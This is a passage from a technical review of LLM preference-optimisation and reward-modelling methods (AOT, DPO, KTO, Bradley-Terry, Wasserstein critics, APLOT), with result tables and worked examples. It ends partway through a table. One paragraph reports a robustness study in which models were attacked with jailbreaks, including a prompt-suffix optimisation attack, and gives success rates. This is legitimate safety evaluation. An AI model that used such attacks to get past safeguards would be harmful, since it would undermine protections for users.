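In their main experiment, Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, an instruction-tuned variant of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of over 60,000 comparisons. They tested it on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against reference answers. The model won 17.1% of the time before this training, 31.3% after training with the unpaired version, and 29.9% with the paired version. It won 27.4% with DPO and 27.7% with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. With Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also works on unpaired data, it won 24.9%.

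They repeated the comparison on four more models, using Llama-3-70B as a cheaper judge. It gave higher scores than GPT-4 on Merlinite but ranked the methods in the same order. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | KTO | IPO | AOT paired | AOT unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B | 28.8 | 36.8 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
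| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 14.3 | 28.6 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.4 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 34.3 |

The most informative comparison is between DPO and unpaired AOT, which differ only in whether they match responses by pair or by rank. Both apply a logistic loss to the same log-ratios, with the same data and β (0.01). Over four training runs on Merlinite with different random seeds, unpaired AOT averaged 48.1% (standard deviation 0.35) and DPO averaged 39.2% (standard deviation 2.35). That gap is too large to be due to chance. The 2.7-point gap on Llama-3-8B is not much larger than DPO's standard deviation on Merlinite. Paired AOT averaged 46.8% over the four runs and IPO averaged 45.7%, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation.

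Surprisingly, matching by rank did better on data that came with pairs, and the version of AOT that ignores the pairs beat the paired version on four of the five models. Melnyk and colleagues don't isolate the reason. One possible explanation is the more even gradient weights in the example above.

The advantage is also mostly confined to AlpacaEval. On six other benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic, the methods scored similarly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, unpaired AOT raised Merlinite's score from 45.2% to 51.8%, but KTO reached 53.9%. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers, and it can favour long ones. Length doesn't seem to explain AOT's standing on the public leaderboard in May 2024, where its Merlinite model scored 29.9% before a correction for length and 31.7% after.

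The logistic loss worked better than a squared hinge or a least-squares loss. Replacing the ordinary sort with a smoothed one that gradients can pass through made little difference. The paired version went from 43.8% to 44.3%, and the unpaired version from 49.2% to 48.4%.

Larger batches helped, up to 35 examples per GPU, the most that fit. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the gradient from a sorted batch is generally biased and that the bias vanishes as the batch grows. This theorem fits the batch-size finding better than the sample-complexity result they connect it with, which is about the size of the training set.

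### Later comparisons by other groups

Zhu, Bai and colleagues used AOT as a baseline in a test of resistance to harmful requests. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 comparisons and attacked each in six ways. Attacks succeeded less often against AOT than against DPO in all 18 combinations of model and attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, an attack that optimises a suffix to the prompt succeeded 38.6% of the time against AOT and 45.0% against DPO. Some other gaps were within the variation between runs.

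This is weak evidence for sorting in particular, because the total batch size was 4, on four GPUs. If each GPU held one comparison, as in ordinary data-parallel training, and sorted only its own batch, AOT's loss was identical to DPO's, so any difference in results came from other settings or from chance. Even if all four comparisons were in one batch, there was little to sort.

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, also ran AOT as a baseline, and their own method, OTPO, did better on AlpacaEval 2. OTPO keeps DPO's logistic loss on pairs but uses transport to match the tokens of the chosen response with similar tokens in the rejected one, giving well-matched tokens more weight in the margin. This result suggests that gains are possible without giving up the pairs, though it doesn't show whether AOT beats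 DPO.

PLOT, a method proposed by Zhu, Bai and colleagues, applies the one-dimensional formula to tokens rather than scores. It adds to the training loss the W1 distance between the model's next-token distribution and a target distribution built from the tokens that are more frequent in chosen responses. PLOT places each token on a line at a position equal to the length of its embedding vector. Two unrelated tokens with equally long vectors are therefore at distance zero, so the line captures little of their meaning. Adding PLOT to DPO still cut the success rate of one attack from 8.6% to 4.3%. Replacing W1 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a rate of 5.8%, so much of the benefit came from the target distribution rather than from transport.

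### When the data have no pairs

A distributional objective is the natural choice when labels apply to single responses, such as a user's thumbs up or down, a safety reviewer's judgment that an answer is acceptable or not, or a program's pass or fail on a test suite. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, tests label each candidate program separately. DPO can use these labels only by pairing a passing program with a failing one for the same task, so unlike methods that work on single labels, it can learn nothing from a task on which every candidate passed or every candidate failed.

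KTO is the main alternative to AOT here. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) gives KTO's loss as 1 - sigmoid(β · (log-ratio - baseline)) for a desirable response, with the sign inside the sigmoid reversed for an undesirable one. The baseline is an average log-ratio computed from the batch. KTO therefore pushes all good responses above the same baseline and all bad ones below it, while AOT pushes each good response above the bad response of the same rank.

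Melnyk and colleagues compared AOT and KTO on unpaired data by training Merlinite on two datasets with one scored response per prompt. They added up each response's ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and labeled it chosen if the total was above the median and rejected otherwise. On HelpSteer, with around 35,000 examples, AOT and KTO finished within a point of each other on all six benchmarks. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset with over 300,000 examples, AOT scored 56.3% on the truthfulness benchmark and KTO 43.5%, but the other five results were again within a point. They report no AlpacaEval results for these runs, so they don't show whether AOT's clearest advantage on the paired dataset also holds on unpaired data.

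A separate reward model trained on unpaired labels may learn to recognise topics instead of judging answers, whichever distributional objective it uses. If most programming answers in the data passed and most translations failed, the model could separate the two distributions by topic alone. Balancing the labels within each topic reduces the problem. Pairing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt removes it, but only for prompts that have both.

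## How does the result differ from what the logistic loss learns?

Most preference data come in pairs, so a developer can usually train the same network with either the Bradley-Terry loss or the critic objective. Both raise the scores of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones. They differ in how strongly each comparison changes the scores, and in the scores they would converge to with unlimited data.

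### How much each comparison counts

The derivative of log(1 + exp(-margin)) with respect to the margin is -sigmoid(-margin). Gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss therefore increases a pair's margin with a weight of sigmoid(-margin), which is 0.95 at margin -3, 0.5 at margin 0 and 0.05 at margin 3. A misranked pair with margin -3 counts about 20 times as much as a correctly ranked pair with margin 3. The critic objective is the average margin, so every pair has a weight of 1.

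When all pairs are weighted equally, easy pairs never stop influencing training. Their margins keep growing until the Lipschitz constraint stops them, and because all pairs share the same network, this growth can reduce the margins of harder pairs. Suppose a linear head uses two features and the data contain one safety comparison and one coding comparison. The chosen hidden state minus the rejected one is (4, 1) for the safety pair and (-1, 1) for the coding pair. These differences add up to (3, 2), so the weight vector of length 1 that maximizes the average margin is (0.83, 0.55). It gives the safety pair a margin of 3.88 but ranks the coding pair incorrectly, with a margin of -0.28. Weights of (0, 1) would rank both pairs correctly with a margin of 1 each, but the average margin would fall from 1.80 to 1.

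Minimising the logistic loss under the same limit, |w| ≤ 1, gives weights of about (0.27, 0.96), with margins of 2.04 for safety and 0.69 for coding. Both pairs are in the right order because widening a margin that is already around 2 lowers the loss very little. The difference between the two results comes entirely from the shape of the loss. A more flexible head would reduce the trade-off between the two pairs, but the Lipschitz constraint would still force nearby responses to have similar scores.

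The logistic loss also has no minimum if the network can rank every training pair correctly, because multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 always lowers the loss. But its gradient shrinks quickly as the margin increases. The margin grows at the rate exp(-margin), so it increases with the logarithm of training time, while an unconstrained critic's margin increases at a steady rate.

### The logistic loss also depends on distance

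It would be wrong to conclude that only the critic is sensitive to the geometry of the hidden states. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that the Bradley-Terry gradient has two factors. For a linear head, one pair changes the weights in the direction

sigmoid(-margin) · (chosen hidden state - rejected hidden state)

The length of this update is the prediction error times the distance between the two hidden states. If two pairs have the same margin but one pair's hidden states are ten times as far apart, its update is ten times as large. For the layers below the head, Xie and colleagues derived an upper bound of the same form, assuming the network is smooth. They also measured gradients on pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, and the gradients grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning category had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.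 Many of its pairs are nearly identical texts, one of which contains a decisive mistake.

For the critic, the same calculation leaves only the difference between hidden states. There is no prediction error to reduce the influence of distant pairs once the network ranks them correctly. In the example above, the safety pair's hidden states are 4.12 apart and the coding pair's are 1.41 apart, so the safety pair has more influence.

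Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's logistic loss by μ / distance, where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. They trained reward models from two small language models on two sets of 80,000 comparisons: a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which combines several open datasets, and a curated set from Skywork. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

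| Base model and data | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement is in reasoning, as expected from the gradient analysis. Scores in other categories changed less, and some fell. The Llama model trained on Skywork lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. Without the running average, the Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback averaged 67.8%, well below its score with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this to drift in the scale of the hidden states during training, which also makes a Lipschitz constraint on the head alone ineffective.

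A developer could apply the same division to the critic. In the two-pair example, this gives weights of (0.27, 0.96), which are almost exactly the logistic solution and rank both pairs correctly. The objective would then measure the distance between reweighted versions of the chosen and rejected distributions, in which close pairs count for more.

### Density ratio or Kantorovich potential

Suppose now that data are unlimited and the network can represent any function the objective allows. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley-Terry loss then has a simple solution if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are independent draws:

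r(x, y) = log(p_chosen(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x))

The probability of seeing y chosen and z rejected is p_chosen(y) · p_rejected(z), and the probability of the reverse is p_chosen(z) · p_rejected(y). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that y beats z, which equal y's density ratio divided by z's. The Bradley-Terry model sets the same odds to exp(r(y) - r(z)), so setting r to the log density ratio satisfies the model exactly. For example, if y makes up 6% of chosen and 2% of rejected responses, its score is log 3, or 1.10. If z makes up 1% of chosen and 4% of rejected responses, its score is log(1/4), or -1.39, and the odds that y beats z are 12 to 1.

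Independence is realistic when a strong model writes the chosen responses and a weak one writes the rejected responses, but it doesn't hold when an annotator compares two particular answers. If the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the true rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. These rewards generally differ from the log density ratio.

The critic uses the same two densities differently. Its objective is the sum, over all responses, of

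score · (p_chosen - p_rejected)

so only the difference between the densities matters. A response that makes up 6% of chosen and 2% of rejected responses has a surplus of 4 percentage points, and so does one that makes up 60% and 56%, although their log ratios are 1.10 and 0.07. The optimal transport plan moves mass from responses with a surplus to responses with a deficit. Along every route it uses, the Kantorovich potential has to fall by exactly the distance travelled. The labels therefore determine which responses have surpluses and deficits, and how large these are, but the ground metric determines how far apart the scores are.

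The sigmoid of a critic margin doesn't estimate how often people would prefer one answer to another, because doubling every ground distance doubles every margin without changing people's preferences. A developer could rescale the margins to fit held-out comparisons, but that wouldn't correct any that had the wrong sign.

The potential also needn't be unique. Its score for a response with no surplus or deficit doesn't affect the objective, so every value the constraint permits is equally good, whereas the log density ratio of such a response is exactly 0.

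### How the critic can prefer a worse response

Because the learned reward depends on the ground metric, it can rank responses in the wrong order even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Suppose a programming question has three possible answers. A is a good program with a true reward of 2. B is slower and written quite differently, with a true reward of 1. C is identical to A except for a serious bug, and has a true reward of -2.

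A sampler draws two answers with replacement, and each answer has probability 1/3 on each draw. People then choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model, so A beats B with probability sigmoid(1) = 0.731, A beats C with probability sigmoid(4) = 0.982, and B beats C with probability sigmoid(3) = 0.953.

On average, A is paired with B in 2 out of 9 draws, with C in 2 out of 9, and with itself in 1 out of 9. A's share of the chosen responses is therefore (2 · 0.731 + 2 · 0.982 + 1) / 9 = 0.492. The other shares are calculated the same way.

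| Answer | True reward | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.492 | 0.175 | +0.317 |
| B | 1 | 0.383 | 0.284 | +0.098 |
| C | -2 | 0.126 | 0.541 | -0.415 |

(The differences come from unrounded shares.)

Now suppose the ground metric places the answers on a line, with B at 0, A at 1 and C at 2. This is plausible for a metric based on embeddings, since A and C are almost the same text. The critic has to maximise

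0.317 · f(A) + 0.098 · f(B) - 0.415 · f(C)

Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so we can set f(C) to 0. Both remaining terms have positive coefficients, so f(A) and f(B) should be as large as possible. A is 1 away from C and B is 2 away, so f(A) can be at most 1 and f(B) at most 2. Both can reach their maximum together because these values differ by 1, which is the distance between A and B.

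The optimal scores are therefore 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C. The critic ranks B first, although people prefer A to B 73% of the time. The objective is 0.514 at this solution, while no scorer that ranks A at least as high as B can exceed 0.415, so better optimisation makes the wrong ranking more likely. On the same data, the logistic loss recovers the true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and -2 for C, up to an additive constant.

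The calculation also shows which metrics avoid the problem. For any metric, the optimal critic gives A and B scores equal to their distances from C, and the triangle inequality guarantees that these two scores are compatible. A therefore outranks B only if it is farther from C. If all three distances are equal, A and B tie. If each distance equals the difference in true reward, the scores are 4, 3 and 0, which match the true rewards up to a constant. But a developer who knew those distances would have little need to train a reward model. In practice, the result depends on how closely distances in some embedding follow quality, and they follow it poorly for near-copies that differ by one serious error.

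The critic's ranking also changes with how often each answer comes up. Suppose the rewards and metric stay the same, but the sampler produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%. B now loses to A so often that it is rejected more than it is chosen, and the differences are +0.274 for A, -0.106 for B and -0.168 for C. Mass moves from A to B and C, each a distance of 1 away, so the best scores are 1 for A and 0 for both B and C. A now ranks first, but the critic no longer distinguishes a slow program from a broken one. The logistic loss would still recover 2, 1 and -2, because changing how often a pair comes up doesn't change the probability that each answer wins.

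### Order consistency and the trained policy

The importance of such errors depends on how the policy uses the score. Sun and colleagues treat order consistency as the goal of reward modelling, meaning that the learned reward should be a strictly increasing function of the true one. A critic with the first set of scores above is not order-consistent. If a developer used it to pick the best of several sampled answers, it would keep B whenever both A and B were among them.

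A loss can get the order right without using the pairs. Sun and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response was chosen or rejected, and use its logit (the log-odds of "chosen") as the reward. In the three-answer example, with each answer equally likely, this logit is the log of the ratio of the chosen share to the rejected share: 1.03 for A, 0.30 for B and -1.46 for C. These values are in the right order, though their spacing differs from that of the true rewards. The classifier and the critic both work from the same shares, without information about which answers were compared, so the critic's misranking comes from the ground metric, not from discarding the pairing.

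Sun and colleagues compared the classifier with Bradley-Terry models, using simulated annotators, two datasets and six base models. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, then scored the picks with another reward model that stood in for human judgement. The classifiers' picks generally scored higher. This is evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't essential, but it isn't evidence for the critic, because the classifier keeps a logistic loss and has no ground metric.

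Their theoretical guarantee is less reassuring. Under the theorem, a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will also agree with the true order, provided annotators are more accurate on pairs that differ more in quality. But guaranteeing about 95% agreement with the true order requires 99.99% agreement with the labels, as well as annotators who are almost always right. If labels are as random as the Bradley-Terry model implies, no reward model could agree with them that often on new comparisons.

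The penalised objective also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 1. With the true rewards, the optimal policy gives A 72% of the time, B 27% and C 1%. With the classifier's scores, the figures are 64%, 31% and 5%, so the order stays the same but the broken program appears more often. With the critic's scores of 1, 2 and 0, the optimal policy gives A 24% of the time, B 67% and C 9%.

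*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a constraint makes the best policy depend on the spacing between rewards, not just their order. Responses D, E and F have Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, log 9 (2.20) and log 2 (0.69), and the policy must produce D exactly twice as often as E. Mixing D and E this way gives a mean reward of 0.73, which beats always producing F. If a reward model scored E at 2.00 instead of 2.20, the order would be the same, but the mixture's mean would fall to 0.67, below F's reward. A penalty for drifting from the reference can act as a softer constraint of this kind. Even with the exact rewards, the policy with the higher mean isn't the one people prefer in this example, since they choose F over a draw from the mixture 50.5% of the time.

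### What each objective learns from best-of-N data

Developers often build preference data by sampling N answers and pairing the best, as the chosen response, with a worse one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive what the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such data. They first consider the case where the rejected response is a fresh, independent sample from the same model. The learned reward is then the log density ratio, and it preserves the true order.

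Let F(y) be the probability that a random sample is no better than y. If no single response has much probability, y is about N · F(y)^(N-1) times as common among the best of N as among ordinary samples. The learned reward is therefore approximately

log N + (N - 1) · log F(y)

With N = 4, a response at the 80th percentile scores 3 · log 2 = 2.08 more than one at the 40th. The gap would be the same whether their true rewards differed by 0.1 or by 10. Here the spacing between scores learned with the logistic loss comes from the sampling procedure, even though their order comes from the labels, so the margins don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

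The critic would lose more. A response has a surplus if N · F(y)^(N-1) exceeds 1, which for N = 4 means it is above the 63rd percentile. The critic would move mass from the top 37% of responses to the bottom 63%, and the ground metric would strongly influence the order within each group.

In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one, either at random or as the worst of them, so the two are not independent. If the judge is consistent, the better response in any pair always wins, so the logistic loss keeps falling as the margins grow and has no bounded minimiser. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the rewards are bounded, the learned margins approach those of the independent version as N grows. On this common type of data, the Bradley-Terry loss therefore also needs an external limit, though not one based on distances between texts.

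A larger N widens the margins of the learned reward, which makes the order easier to learn, but it leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8, although larger values of N did better on small datasets. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with N = 2. The N = 2 dataset required half as many generated answers, but N = 2 never became more accurate than larger values of N on these prompts.

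### Preferences that no score can represent

The logistic loss is less dependable when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues prove that it then minimises the average KL divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the fitted scores reproduce each response's overall win rate against the mix of responses in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response.

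When preferences form a cycle, the scores that the logistic loss learns can change with how often each response is sampled, even if nobody's preferences change. Three people can each rank three responses consistently and still produce a cycle in which two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all three responses are equally common in the data, each wins half its comparisons, and the logistic loss gives them equal scores. If A makes up half the samples and B and C a quarter each, C and B are both compared with A more often. C usually beats A and B usually loses to it, so C's win rate rises to 54% and B's falls to 46%. The fitted scores are then about 0.17 for C, 0 for A and -0.17 for B.

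The critic can't represent the cycle either. With equally common responses, the chosen and rejected distributions are identical, so the objective is 0 for every permitted scorer and training doesn't favor any of them. With the uneven mix, C is chosen more often than it is rejected, B is rejected more often than it is chosen by the same margin, and A is chosen and rejected equally often. If the distance between every pair of responses is 1, C scores 1, B scores 0 and A can have any score from 0 to 1. Both objectives then rank C above B, although two thirds of people prefer B to C. Representing the cycle requires a model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one wins.

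### Separating scores without a transport distance

A developer who mainly wants good and bad answers to have clearly different scores may not need a Wasserstein objective. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response's rating is higher than the rejected one's, with the two ratings drawn independently from their distributions. This loss keeps the original pairs and needs no distance between texts.

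The gradient pushes the two distributions apart. Moving a little of the chosen response's probability from rating k to k + 1 raises its chance of winning in proportion to the probability that the rejected response has rating k. If the rejected response is certain to get a 6, moving the chosen response from 6 to 7 turns a tie into a win, while moving it from 7 to 9 doesn't change the chance of winning. The difference of means would increase by 1 for the first move and by 2 for the second.

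The test of this separation used 100 answers that experts had selected as good and 100 they had selected as bad. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons alone generally scored good answers above 5 and bad ones below 5. A version also trained on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" scored most good answers between 7 and 9 and most bad ones between 1 and 3. In a separate test, replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry on the same base model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

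However, wider separation didn't reliably improve the ranking. Adding the quality labels lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks from 74.2% to 73.9%. The average also fell slightly at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but rose from 73.1% to 73.8% at 72 billion. According to the paper, the reason may be noise in the quality labels, many of which came from an AI system with only simple manual correction.

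## What happened when transport distances were used to train reward models?

No published study seems to have trained a language reward model purely by maximising the Wasserstein distance between chosen and rejected responses, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. The closest available evidence comes from several groups that used optimal transport in other parts of reward training.

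The most similar design is in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which gives a language model two scoring heads. One head learns the reward from preference pairs. The other is a critic with a gradient penalty, trained much like the one described earlier, but it compares texts from a source domain with texts from a target domain (two languages, say) instead of chosen responses with rejected ones. The critic learns to separate the domains, while the language model is trained to adjust its hidden states to shrink the distance between them. A Wasserstein critic can therefore be attached to a language model, but here its score isn't the reward.

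### APLOT: transport inside the Bradley-Terry loss

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, keep the Bradley-Terry loss and use transport to decide how large each margin should be. They subtract a target μ from the margin:

loss = log(1 + exp(-(margin - μ)))

With μ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. A positive μ makes training push harder on a pair already in the right order. Each pair gets its own μ, which should be large if the two responses are hard to tell apart and small if the model already separates them clearly.

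For each batch, the method works out the targets as follows:

1. Compute a cost for every combination of a chosen response i and a rejected response j, including responses to different prompts.
2. Find the cheapest plan for moving mass from the chosen responses to the rejected ones. An entropy term with weight 0.1 spreads the mass over several matches, which makes the plan faster to compute.
3. For each chosen response, multiply the mass on each of its matches by the cost of that match. The sum is μ.

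The cost has two parts:

cost(i, j) = γ · similarity(i, j) + (1 - γ) · (1 - sigmoid(chosen score i - rejected score j))

Similarity here is the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last token, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The weight γ defaults to 0.5.

This cost is not a ground metric. A metric gives identical responses a distance of 0, but this cost is 0.75 for two identical responses with equal scores and lower for dissimilar responses. The total is therefore not a Wasserstein distance between the chosen and rejected responses, and the duality theorem behind the critic objective doesn't apply to it.

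It also causes a problem for the targets. The cheapest plan avoids expensive matches, and the expensive matches are the hard pairs. Suppose a batch has two comparisons. In the hard one, the responses score 1.0 and 0.8 and have a similarity of 0.9. In the easy one, they score 2.0 and -1.0 and have a similarity of 0.3. Responses to different prompts have a similarity of 0.2. The costs are then:

| | Rejected response, hard pair | Rejected response, easy pair |
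|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, hard pair | 0.675 | 0.160 |
| Chosen response, easy pair | 0.216 | 0.174 |

Keeping the original pairs would give a total transport cost of 0.675 + 0.174 = 0.849, while swapping them gives 0.160 + 0.216 = 0.376. The plan puts 91% of the mass on the swapped matches, so the hard pair's own cost of 0.675 has little influence. The method is meant to give the hard pair the larger target, but the targets come out at 0.102 for the hard pair and 0.106 for the easy pair. If the entropy weight were 1 instead of 0.1, the mass would spread more evenly and the targets would be 0.194 and 0.099, in the intended order. Zhu and colleagues warn that whether a transport method works can depend on the choice of cost and the scale of the entropy term. Li and colleagues test different values of γ but report no such test for the entropy weight.

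Two invented pairs can't show how often this happens in real training, but with a larger batch there are more possible plans that avoid matching distant points.

Equal targets also raise the gradient weight of easy pairs by a larger percentage than that of hard pairs. In the example, the easy pair's weight rises about 11%, from 0.047 to 0.052, and the hard pair's rises about 6%, from 0.450 to 0.476.

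The targets also depend on comparing scores across prompts, even though those scores have no common zero point. Adding 5 to both scores for one prompt changes that prompt's target, although the margin between the two scores stays the same.

A positive target also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss gives a margin of log 3, or 1.10, while a fixed target of 1 gives 1.78. A still scores higher than B, but the sigmoid of the margin no longer gives the share of people who prefer A. A policy trained on these scores would also drift further from its reference unless the developer raised β.

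### What APLOT's experiments found

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. They tested it on held-out comparisons from the same source and on three unfamiliar datasets: HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), expert judgements of MT-Bench answers, and RewardBench. The table gives accuracies in percent and includes GRM, a method that regularises the hidden states with a second training loss.

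| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, fixed target of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| GRM with a DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| GRM with a fine-tuning loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 73.2 |

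(APLOT's RewardBench figure is the mean of its four category scores. The paper prints 74.1, which doesn't match them.)

APLOT scores highest in every column, beating plain Bradley-Terry by 5 to 11 points. On the 1,000 held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so APLOT's 5-point lead over Bradley-Terry there is probably real, but its 2.3-point lead over the better GRM variant is less certain.

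A larger doubt is that Li and colleagues copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper instead of running the baselines themselves, so any difference in training settings would look like an effect of the loss. In the NormBT experiments, a Gemma-2B model trained on Unified-Feedback with the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored nearly 8 points higher on RewardBench than the baseline in Li and colleagues' table, and only about 1 point below APLOT. That model had twice as much training data, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gain of this size is clearly possible without a new loss.

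The RewardBench category scores don't fit the paper's explanation very well either. If APLOT works by separating similar responses, it should help most on difficult comparisons. But more than half of its gain over Bradley-Terry comes from safety, where the score rose from 59.9% to 80.8%. On reasoning it scored 72.2%, slightly below the 72.7% from a fixed target of 1. On the difficult chat comparisons it improved from 37.3% to 42.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

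With larger models the advantage mostly disappears. Li and colleagues used APLOT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork dataset, and the model scored 92.1% on RewardBench. The same table lists a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B at 91.8%, and Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter reward model at 92.5%. They also trained the Skywork model further with APLOT and reported 94.4%, but its category scores average 93.4%, so the gain is 0.9 points instead of 1.9. They did not run a control that gave the Skywork model the same extra training with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

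On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors without being swayed by attractive style, the model trained from Llama scored 71.6% (again averaging the categories) and the Skywork model scored 70.1%. The gains were about 3 points each on chat and maths, and there was no gain on code.

#### Does the transport plan matter?

Only the comparison between APLOT and PointMargin, a simpler version that adds up a chosen response's costs without computing a transport plan, isolates the transport step. On 40,000 Skywork comparisons, both versions exceeded 90% validation accuracy within half a pass through the data, while the baselines hadn't reached a similar level after a full pass. APLOT finished above 94%, PointMargin a little lower, and the baselines between 88% and 92%.

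This comparison can't separate the effect of the transport plan from the effect of scale unless the two versions' targets had the same average size in practice. The published formulas give them very different sizes. In a batch of 32, each chosen response carries 1/32 of the mass and no cost exceeds 1, so APLOT's target is at most about 0.03, which would barely change the Bradley-Terry gradient. PointMargin adds up 32 costs without weighting them, so if the average cost is 0.5, its target is 16. The paper's constraint on the plan leaves the scale unclear, so the code may rescale the mass.

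Values of γ between 0.4 and 0.6 did best, which suggests that both similarity and score differences contribute. But Li and colleagues tested γ on the same kinds of test set as the main results, so the choice of 0.5 may be partly fitted to those sets.

#### Noise and optimisation

Li and colleagues also added 20% label noise to 20,000 Skywork comparisons. APLOT's accuracy averaged 76.2% over three test sets, compared with 72.4% for plain Bradley-Terry and 75.2% for PosReg, a regularised variant of Bradley-Terry. Most of APLOT's lead over plain Bradley-Terry came from HHH-Alignment, where it scored 81.8% against 72.9%. On Unified-Feedback the difference was only 0.3 points. APLOT also led in the earlier experiment without added noise, and the paper reports no run on these 20,000 comparisons without it, so the result doesn't show that APLOT loses less accuracy to wrong labels.

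Two experiments used the reward model to choose new responses or train on them. In the first, Li and colleagues sampled up to 405 answers to each of 300 prompts from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They kept the answer that their reward model scored highest, then scored it with a larger "gold" reward model. With APLOT, the gold score kept rising as the number of samples grew, while several baselines levelled off or declined. The gold model came from the Skywork project, which also released the training comparisons, so the two reward models could share errors that this test wouldn't detect.

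The second experiment used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its average over nine benchmarks was 55.7% before training, 56.9% after training on the Skywork model's scores and 58.6% after training on APLOT's. Much of APLOT's lead over Skywork comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the APLOT-trained model solved 10 more. Without HumanEval, the lead shrinks from 1.6 to 1.1 points. The APLOT-trained model also scored 3.2 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

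Li and colleagues don't report repeating any of these experiments with different random seeds, so it's hard to know whether a second run would give the same order, especially where the differences are small.

### Predicting a distribution of opinions

Other designs use transport to make a reward model's predictions match people's judgements, so they minimise the distance as an error instead of maximising it as a separation. SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), is one of these designs and is meant to cope with wrong labels.

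An early example is the Distributional Preference Reward Model, or DPRM, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, designed for cases where people disagree about an answer. DPRM looks at one response at a time and predicts what share of people would put it in each of six categories:

| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
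| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | -1 |
| Helpful, harmful | -1 |
| Neutral, harmful | -1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | -3 |

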